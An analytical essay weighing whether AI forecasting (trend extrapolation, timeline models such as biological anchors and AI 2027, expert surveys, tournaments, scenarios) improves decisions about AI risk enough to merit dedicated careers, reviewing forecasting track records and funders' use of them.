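# Does AI forecasting improve decisions about AI risk enough to deserve dedicated talent?

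## What AI forecasters do and the argument for making it a career

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating how fast artificial intelligence will advance, what it will be able to do by a given date, and what harm or benefit may follow. Its best-known products are AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability for each year. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, or transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters define both terms somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap between their dates.

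Several organisations now employ full-time AI forecasters, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, recommends forecasting as a career. If that advice is wrong, it may draw people away from safety research or government, where many good forecasters could also work. Disputes about the advice tend to go wrong early, when someone finds a fault in one kind of forecasting and concludes that the other kinds share it.

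### Five kinds of forecasting

Trend extrapolation is the forecasting method that stays closest to measured data. The forecaster takes a quantity, such as the computing power used to train AI models, and projects it forward along its past path. Epoch AI, in *Making sense of AI*, traces its origins to 2021, when volunteers began collecting data on hundreds of machine learning models. Its staff now maintain databases of AI chips, training compute, investment and data centres, and run their own tests of new models. According to its *2025 impact report* (2026), Epoch AI published more than a hundred outputs in 2025. Much of this work is measurement rather than forecasting.

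Perhaps the most-watched trend of 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the longest task it can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human professional. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. Doubling every four months would increase it eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. Wiblin also gives a good reason not to trust such extrapolations blindly. At its growth rate in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic would have had revenue equal to current world GDP by early 2028. The time horizon is also based on fairly cleanly specified software, security and machine learning tasks, which AI does best. Forecasting a date for AGI from this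 trend also requires someone to decide what time horizon would amount to AGI, which can't be determined from the data.

Forecasters try to fill this gap with timeline models, which combine estimates of several inputs into a date. The classic example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Cotra first estimated, by analogy with biology, how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. One anchor was the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another, far larger, was the computation that all nervous systems performed over evolution. Cotra weighted six such anchors to get a probability distribution for the computation required, then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the most that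 anyone would spend on a single training run. The result is a probability, for each year, that someone could afford enough computation to train a transformative model.

Newer models rely less on biology. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, built one that predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute this would take. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. Supporters will call that responsiveness, but critics will question how useful the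 earlier date was for planning.

Expert surveys collect predictions from people who know the field instead of using a model. The largest, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The review says that surveys capture direct knowledge of technical progress, but that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field and that their results depend heavily on wording. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully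 automatable, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% date moved to 2116.

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on well-defined future events and scoring them against what happens. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. People who consistently do well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, are called "superforecasters". Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record, works this way, as does Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from a large community. Metaculus describes a job on its AI team that involves writing questions, running tournaments, coordinating with its paid "Pro Forecasters" and building quantitative models. Writing questions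 is hard because a question like "will AI be dangerous?" can't be scored, so the forecaster has to find a measurable event that stands in for the worry and still matters to someone.

The yearly survey in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is a simple example of AI forecasting. It covers topics such as benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. In the 2025 round, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

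Scenarios give up the most likelihood in exchange for detail. A scenario is a story of one way events could unfold, and the best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail and offering specific hypotheses is valuable even when any particular one is improbable. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true as told. A scenario can therefore get many details wrong and still have been sensible to write, which also makes it hard to say what would count as failure.

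In practice the five kinds draw on each other, and the AI Futures Project works on three of them. But their errors have different sources. For example, a wrong choice of anchor can invalidate a timeline model even if the chip sales data that went into it are accurate.

### The career case

80,000 Hours argues for this career in its review *Forecasting research and implementation*. Small groups of people in governments and other institutions have to make judgment calls on matters such as going to war or deploying a new technology. Human judgment is often biased, but rigorous forecasting techniques can improve it. The review draws on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of the superforecaster. Few people work on such techniques or on getting institutions to adopt them, so a newcomer could make a large difference to a field that 80,000 Hours calls "nascent".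 And since institutions deal with every other problem, improving their judgment could help with almost all of them.

This is an argument for better institutional decisions in general, and it hardly mentions AI timelines. It describes two career routes, and a reader could follow either without ever estimating when AGI will arrive. One is to test decision-making methods in a behavioural science laboratory, probably after a PhD. These methods include calibration training (practice at matching one's confidence to one's accuracy) and the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds. The other is to work in government or consulting to get proven methods into use. AI is mentioned as one of several areas of catastrophic risk, alongside nuclear security and biorisk, and the recommended organisations include AI Impacts and Metaculus.

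The case for AI forecasting further assumes that techniques that work on geopolitical questions, many of which resolve within a year or so, also work on a technology without close precedent. That may be true, but the review offers no evidence for it, and 80,000 Hours says the whole recommendation rests on a "medium-depth investigation".

How highly 80,000 Hours ranks the path today is not entirely clear. In its review, 80,000 Hours calls it a priority path and says that for someone well suited it may be the best way to have a social impact. A topic archive on the site still lists it under "Top-recommended careers". But in June 2026 the site menu listed eight AI-focused career paths and eight other top paths, and forecasting was in neither group. By November, grantmaking for AI safety had joined the AI list, and forecasting was still missing. The menu links to further reviews, so this is not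 a formal demotion. The omission is probably a side effect of 80,000 Hours turning its strategy towards AGI in 2025. It planned to do little or no new research on careers outside AI while keeping its existing content online, and a review about institutional judgment in general fits awkwardly into that plan.

80,000 Hours now includes some AI forecasting under a different career path, which does appear in the menu. Its review of that path, *Macrostrategy research*, covers big-picture work on how advanced AI might change the world and what to prioritise. The review counts *AI 2027* as an example and the AI Futures Project as a possible employer. It says forecasting skills can be helpful but "are not always essential". Work like writing the next *AI 2027* therefore has a current recommendation, but the one for running AI forecasting tournaments is older and more general.

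### Three premises

Neither review spells out the case for AI forecasting as a use of dedicated talent. Stated in full, it needs three premises:

1. Forecasters can predict the course of AI better than decision-makers would manage unaided.
2. Their forecasts change decisions for the better.
3. The gain exceeds what the same people would achieve in other work.

The first is a comparison, which critics sometimes miss. A forecast can be badly wrong and still be better than what a minister or a foundation would otherwise have assumed. Surveys suggest there is room for improvement, because people's starting assumptions differ so much. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked three groups when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert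 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. An official who shares the public's guess is planning for a date nine years later than the superforecasters'. The survey doesn't show who is right, but at least one group must be far off. By the same comparison, a decision-maker who already reads Epoch AI's free charts has less to gain from another forecaster.

The second premise fails if nobody uses the forecast, or if people use it and make worse decisions than they would have without it, because it was wrong or because they trusted it more than it deserved. The third premise concerns the next person to join the field rather than the field as a whole. Forecasts are easy to copy, and a handful of people may produce most of what decision-makers can absorb.

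80,000 Hours raises several of these doubts about macrostrategy in its own review. It grants that researchers may struggle to improve much on current knowledge, since many of the AI systems they theorise about do not exist yet. It adds that abstract work may fail to reach decision-makers, and that there are few jobs. It responds that such research has already widened the range of AI risks that people work on, and that some people should look ahead while others deal with today's threats. That is a reasonable defence of having some people in the field, but it is less useful for deciding how many there should be.

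The premises also don't apply in the same way to every kind of forecasting, and a single verdict on "AI forecasting" would hide how the kinds differ. Epoch AI's databases could improve a decision without any forecast, because a regulator drafting a rule for the largest training runs first has to know how large they are. A tournament might satisfy the first premise but fail the second because no one's decision depended on the answer, while a scenario could fail the first and satisfy the second.

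### What a forecast is worth

Decision theory has an exact measure for the second premise. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing the forecast, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. An invented example shows how it behaves. A funder can spend fast, on whatever helps at once, or build slowly, by training researchers and founding institutions that pay off years later. The payoffs depend on when AGI comes:

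| | AGI comes soon | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Spend fast | 10 | 4 |
| Build slowly | 2 | 10 |

Suppose the funder starts with a 40% probability of "soon". Spending fast then has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and building slowly has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8, so without a forecast the funder builds slowly.

Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time, whichever way things turn out. The forecaster will answer "soon" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. That answer raises the funder's probability of "soon" to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, and makes spending fast the better choice, with an expected payoff of 8.36 against 4.18 for building slowly. The forecaster will answer "late" with probability 0.56, which lowers the probability of "soon" to 14% and gives building slowly an expected payoff of 8.86. Averaged over both answers, weighted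 by their probabilities, the funder's expected payoff is 8.64. Without a forecast it is 6.8, so the forecast is worth 8.64 − 6.8 = 1.84. A perfect forecast would be worth 3.2.

If the funder instead starts with a 10% probability of "soon" and everything else stays the same, building slowly yields 9.2. An answer of "soon" from the same forecaster raises the probability to 31%, but building slowly still yields more, 7.54 against 5.85. An answer of "late" also favors building slowly, so the funder makes the same choice either way and the forecast has no value.

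The two options break even when the probability of "soon" is 3/7, about 43%. A forecast is useful here only if it can move the funder's probability past that point. If the funder starts at 40%, a forecaster who is right 53% of the time is just good enough to do this. If the funder starts at 10%, the forecaster has to be right more than 87% of the time. The same forecaster can therefore help one funder a good deal and another not at all, and accuracy scores alone are not enough to tell which funder will benefit.

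This assumes that the funder knows how reliable the forecaster is. If the funder starts from 40% and trusts a forecaster who is no better than a coin toss, the expected payoff drops to 6.6, slightly below the 6.8 expected without a forecast. Overconfident forecasts can therefore do harm even when everyone acts in good faith.

The example also assumes that the funder knows the four payoffs, which no real funder can. A timeline forecast informs only the probabilities of the two columns. To estimate the payoffs, such as how much good a new research institute would do if AGI arrived in 2030, a funder would use conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event happens or someone adopts a stated policy. These may be more useful than timelines to a funder whose plan would stay the same under any believable date.

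## Can the course of AI be forecast well enough to act on?

Training researchers or founding an institute takes years to produce results, so planning such work around AI timelines requires forecasts that are accurate five or ten years ahead. There is very little evidence from scored forecasts at that range. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such evidence for Open Philanthropy and concluded that past forecasting exercises are hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but set no standard of reliability. Most old forecasts also gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how confident the forecasters were when they were wrong. And without a simple baseline for comparison, such as assuming that a trend continues, a good score may only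 mean that the questions were easy.

Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but it covers shorter periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, his best-known tournament, ran for one to six months. In an earlier study, "long-term" usually meant three to five years, and accuracy fell toward chance over that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. As of 2019, nobody had shown whether forecasting ten years ahead works.

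The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI forecasting doesn't work for dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he grants that some things about the far future are predictable, including the eventual arrival of AGI, but argues that people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Some people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but they didn't predict the years, 1903 and 1945, and two years before each arrived, others still thought it was fifty years away. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the human brain by about 2010, at ten trillion operations per second, and that strong AI would come with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

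Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, the state of algorithms, and how much computing power AGI needs given those algorithms. Moravec could chart only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. The historical examples are hand-picked, and Muehlhauser says both sides of the debate about long-range forecasting usually argue from such examples. The argument about the three quantities is stronger, and Cotra's biological anchors report is a good test of it because she estimated all three.

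### Biological anchors

Cotra dates transformative AI to the point when growing effective compute reaches the amount needed to train it. The median was around 2050, though later summaries differ by a few years.

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky that biological anchors were meant to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. If someone can afford to train transformative AI by brute force in 2050, somebody will probably have built it by then, by that route or a cheaper one. An unforeseen method would bring the date forward without changing the bound. This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but a weaker defence of the date, because Cotra also saw reasons why the estimate might be too early and decided to treat it as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky also compared the forecast with the alternative, which was most people's intuition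 that transformative AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. Even Moravec's date looked good to him compared with that.

Scott Alexander, who also wrote much of the text of *AI 2027*, rechecked the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data put the growth at about 10.7-fold, which is 3.6-fold growth in computing power (matching Cotra's figure by coincidence) multiplied by a threefold gain from algorithms. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be roughly 30% a year but was about 200%.

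The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. Alexander puts the required increase at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, which would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the computation required shifts the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one at the faster. Errors in the strange biological anchors therefore had a fairly small effect on the date, though critics had spent much of their effort on them.

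Cotra based the 30% mainly on a single paper about image classifiers, which showed that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, or about 68% progress a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a transformative task would be slower and lowered the rate, but acknowledged that this was the least researched part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching a 2012 image classifier.

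To show what happens with better inputs, Alexander relies on Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and got full economic automation in about 2030, compared with Davidson's own median of 2043. Faster growth doesn't explain the whole shift, because Crox also revised the estimate of how much research AI could already automate. His growth figures, about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold in the original model, also differ from Alexander's.

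Both sides can find support in this. Cotra's defenders can point out that computing power did drive progress, smoothly enough to measure, and that correcting one input would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, and none has. But he had also argued that ignorance of a single factor could make the date badly wrong, which is roughly what happened, and that AGI would come well before 2050. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed that the algorithm forecast rested on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, had warned that Cotra was overconfident because the model used single values for key inputs where it needed ranges. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. A funder who trusted that figure would have had little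 reason to hurry.

The corrected date is still a forecast, and so far it mostly agrees with other forecasts. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s implausible, but the Forecasting Research Institute got such a date when it surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in spring 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed.

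### Forecasts that have come due

Shorter-term forecasts can be scored now. In the largest exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

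Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. That supports the first premise if the alternative is an official's unaided guess. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Neither did the group's median forecast, though it was much more accurate than a typical member's. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such a rule tends to predict well, so the result may not hold for AI alone.

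The AI Digest survey drew a different crowd. Its 421 participants were mostly junior AI professionals, recruited online, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. At about the turn of 2025 they forecast where things would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI published the results:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
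| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of benchmarks, made a year ahead by people who follow them closely. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a baseline that was months old. But participants typically expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold, so their forecasts would have been much too low even with an up-to-date baseline.

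LEAP's members had less success. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they forecast the time horizon METR would measure, at 80% success, by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, sits on the panel and was more bullish than most of its members. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, another benchmark, for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before then. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while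 experts did somewhat better. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

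Many of the misses share a cause, so the long list of them is weaker evidence than it looks. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a forecast between the slower and faster trends, and the faster one held. We learn little more from a dozen forecasts that fail for this reason than from one. If progress had slowed instead, company leaders might have had the worst record, and superforecasters might have looked wise. Forecasters can learn from the error, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025. On the spring 2026 questions, superforecasters no longer gave later dates than experts. But someone who now makes every date earlier to correct for past caution is betting that the trend won't change again.

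### *AI 2027* and its timeline model

*AI 2027*, by contrast, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The supporting calculation in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

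Their simpler method extended the trend in METR's time horizons. It started from 15 minutes, the horizon at 80% success in March 2025, and doubled that every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks. Both gave a 40–45% chance to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then brought the forecast forward to account for AI's own contribution to research. A second method began with the date when AI would master a set of machine learning research problems, then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps to real work, such as handling large codebases.

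The forecast depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take roughly six years, until 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they would take about three years, until 2028, even before counting any speed-up from AI research.

Titotal (2025), a computational physicist and blogger, criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If every doubling takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whatever the starting point, even a nanosecond. Titotal also showed that the median curves fitted past data poorly, and drew six curves that could each be defended with some story about the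 data. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders would arrive in 2026, in the 2030s or never. Titotal advised people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to stop basing life decisions on models like this one.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* conceded a bug that changed the forecast by about nine months. Together, all the corrections, including some from another critic, moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project defended the superexponential curve by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. It also argued that people can't avoid making assumptions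 about when AGI will arrive. Someone who starts law school, for example, is implicitly assuming that AGI won't make the degree worthless, and the project argued that a flawed model is a better basis for that assumption than intuition alone.

Titotal was right that the calculation gave a false impression of rigour. But the reply also has a point, because nobody can make a plan "robust to uncertainty" without deciding which dates to take seriously. The scenario was also faster than its authors' central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and Lifland's overall median was already 2030 before the corrections.

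Those medians have kept moving. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out, late 2029 at the start of 2026, and November 2027 by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), although the milestone changed slightly along the way. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. All three forecasters now give most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from an uplift of 2 today and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, so the total reaches the target of 20 in May 2028. METR's study of developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate, and Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September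 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead find it encouraging that calculations based on time horizons, uplift and revenue give similar dates, but they chose the inputs for all three calculations and admit that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

They have also graded the scenario. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put the pace of real events at about 65% of the scenario's. By August the estimate was 70–90%. At 75%, events that take a year in the scenario take sixteen months. The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because they dropped some older predictions in between, and the result depends on which measures they count and how they average them. Even so, the scenario has a better record than the tournament or the surveys, though many readers took it for science fiction. It was too cautious about how much the largest AI company would earn, putting the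 figure at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, as Todd notes, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its boldest claims are about 2027, and nobody can grade those yet.

### Politics, society and catastrophe

Forecasters have done best on quantities that someone already measures every few months. Their predictions of how people and governments respond to AI have been less reliable. In *AI 2027*, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 and the leading American company secures itself against major criminal groups, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that neither has clearly happened. The authors were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect they chose a poor measure. Participants in the AI Digest survey made the same mistake, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological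 and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, which it did. Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

None of this tests forecasts of catastrophe, which are the reason many people care about AI timelines. The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 also scored about as well as those who expected them later. A funder can't settle a dispute between someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% by checking who was better at predicting benchmarks. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick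 Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

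## Do forecasts change what funders, governments and researchers do?

An accurate forecast helps only people whose plans depend on it, and plans that take years to pay off depend most on AI timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would be worth doing if AI companies fully automated their own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high school students is worth little if this happens by 2027, because the students would still be studying. Supporting candidates for state office also makes more sense if automation comes later, since politicians need time to rise. So does building up AI safety research in China, which takes years and matters more if China has caught up in AI by then. For 2027, Forethought favours detailed plans for reducing risk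 with existing techniques.

The same reasoning applies to research and law. A researcher who expects AGI within three years can improve monitoring of today's models, but has little reason to start on a theory that needs ten years of work. Someone with the same expectation would probably seek safety rules inside AI companies, or executive orders, before trying for a treaty. A funder would spend its money faster. But plenty of work is worth doing whichever of these dates is right.

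### Should short timelines get priority whatever their probability?

Some people in AI safety think the exact odds of early AGI hardly matter, because work done now is most valuable if AGI comes soon. Few people are working on the problem today, so each of them contributes more, and a rushed transition is probably more dangerous. If AGI is far off, there will be time to do the slower work later. *What's the short timeline plan?* argues more modestly that even a chance of little more than 10% is enough to require a plan, which should at least make AI models secure against theft by the time they can replace a top researcher. There is a strong case for having a plan, but how many people should work on it still depends on the odds.

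Suppose that work aimed at short timelines does L times as much good, if timelines are short, as work aimed at long timelines does if they are long, and that each is useless in the other case. If p is the probability of short timelines, short-timelines work is the better bet when p × L is greater than 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/(1 + L). That threshold is 25% when L is 3 and about 9% when L is 10. The argument therefore makes forecasts less important but not irrelevant, since someone who puts the probability of short timelines at 5% would need L to be above 19 to favor short-timelines work.

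Forethought disputes that L is large for everyone. On longer timelines, money, researchers and knowledge have more time to grow. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well. Forethought estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize extreme power. At 50%, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to reduce it by more than 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to prefer working on 2027. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The percentages are rough guesses, but I see no reason to doubt that a funder and a researcher who believe the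 same forecast may need to do different things.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written widely on existential risk, objects to planning around any single date. In *Broad Timelines*, he points out that even Kokotajlo, who is well known for short timelines, puts only a 28% chance on transformative AI arriving during the current US presidential term, with 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later dates. A plan that works only if it arrives under one particular president would probably fail. By Ord's own timelines, a book started now has a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, but it keeps 80% of its expected value. One commenter replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, partly because such work tends to stay useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI often doesn't help if it comes early. The commenter put a 25% chance on full automation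 of AI research within two and a half years, which is right at the threshold for L = 3.

If Ord is right, plans should rarely depend on whether the median forecast for AGI is 2028 or 2030. The chance that AGI arrives within two years, or that it doesn't arrive before 2040, matters more, but forecasters seldom include either in their headlines.

### The view that dates don't guide action

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, whether the danger is three years away or thirty. On this view, more accurate forecasts of when it will arrive would not change what has to be done or get people to do it. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky cited an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the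 students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people react to AI in the same way, seeing that others are calm and waiting for a signal that will never come. More recently, he has complained about people "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs".

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, similarly argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that the public already has enough evidence to act and that talk of dates invites quibbling. A commenter replied that forecasts grounded in data had already drawn the attention of people in governments, who would otherwise be working on other problems.

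Yudkowsky's own account of the past suggests that dates do matter. He compares AI to a sinking steamship on which an expert in a smart suit tells the passengers there is a 10% chance it will sink within the week. If that calms people who should be running to the lifeboats, the forecast has changed what they do, and a better one might have helped. People may be more willing to use late dates as an excuse for delay than to act on early ones. A halt would also take years to negotiate, so a government that favours one still has to judge how soon to start.

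### Coefficient Giving

Most public evidence of forecasts' influence shows that decision-makers cite them, but not that the forecasts changed their decisions or made them better. Coefficient Giving is the best place to look for evidence beyond citations, because it explains its reasoning more openly than most companies and governments.

Muehlhauser, who now directs Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that AI timelines are a "key crux" for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking strategy. He said it was updating its analysis of timelines and often took its numbers from Epoch AI's reports. Epoch AI collected this statement for its own impact report, and Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI, so neither is neutral. Muehlhauser's account of how data could influence strategy is still believable, but he doesn't say which grants would have been different without those reports.

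Coefficient Giving has since changed course, partly because of timelines. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It also makes decisions faster, and one team now plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this grantmaking says that their own timelines have shortened, as have those of many experts. But they attribute their own shift to rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of AI. Someone could observe all of these as they happen, without a professional forecaster.

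As a second reason, the grantmaking head says that a wave of new donations may be coming and that organisations need time to grow before they can use it well. The head adds that most of the work would be worth doing even on long timelines. Timelines alone also don't set the pace of the foundation's overall spending, which Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, links to its main donors' wish to give away their money within their lifetimes. So a belief about timelines did change what Coefficient Giving does, but it is unclear how much of that belief came from forecasting.

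A smaller case has a clearer link. Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks cites the 2022 tournament, and the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says the tournament helped to inspire it. Participants had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They had also found that their disagreements about AI risk did not depend on those scores. Both were reasons to fund new benchmarks. AI progressed faster than participants forecast, but the error did no harm here because faster progress only made new benchmarks more urgent. Coefficient Giving might have issued the call anyway.

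### What biological anchors changed

Cotra's report is a good test of whether a bad forecast does damage. If AGI arrives around 2030, the report's median forecast was about twenty years too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky alleges that this forecast and others like it controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He asks for evidence that anyone there with shorter timelines had real power over large sums before ChatGPT came out.

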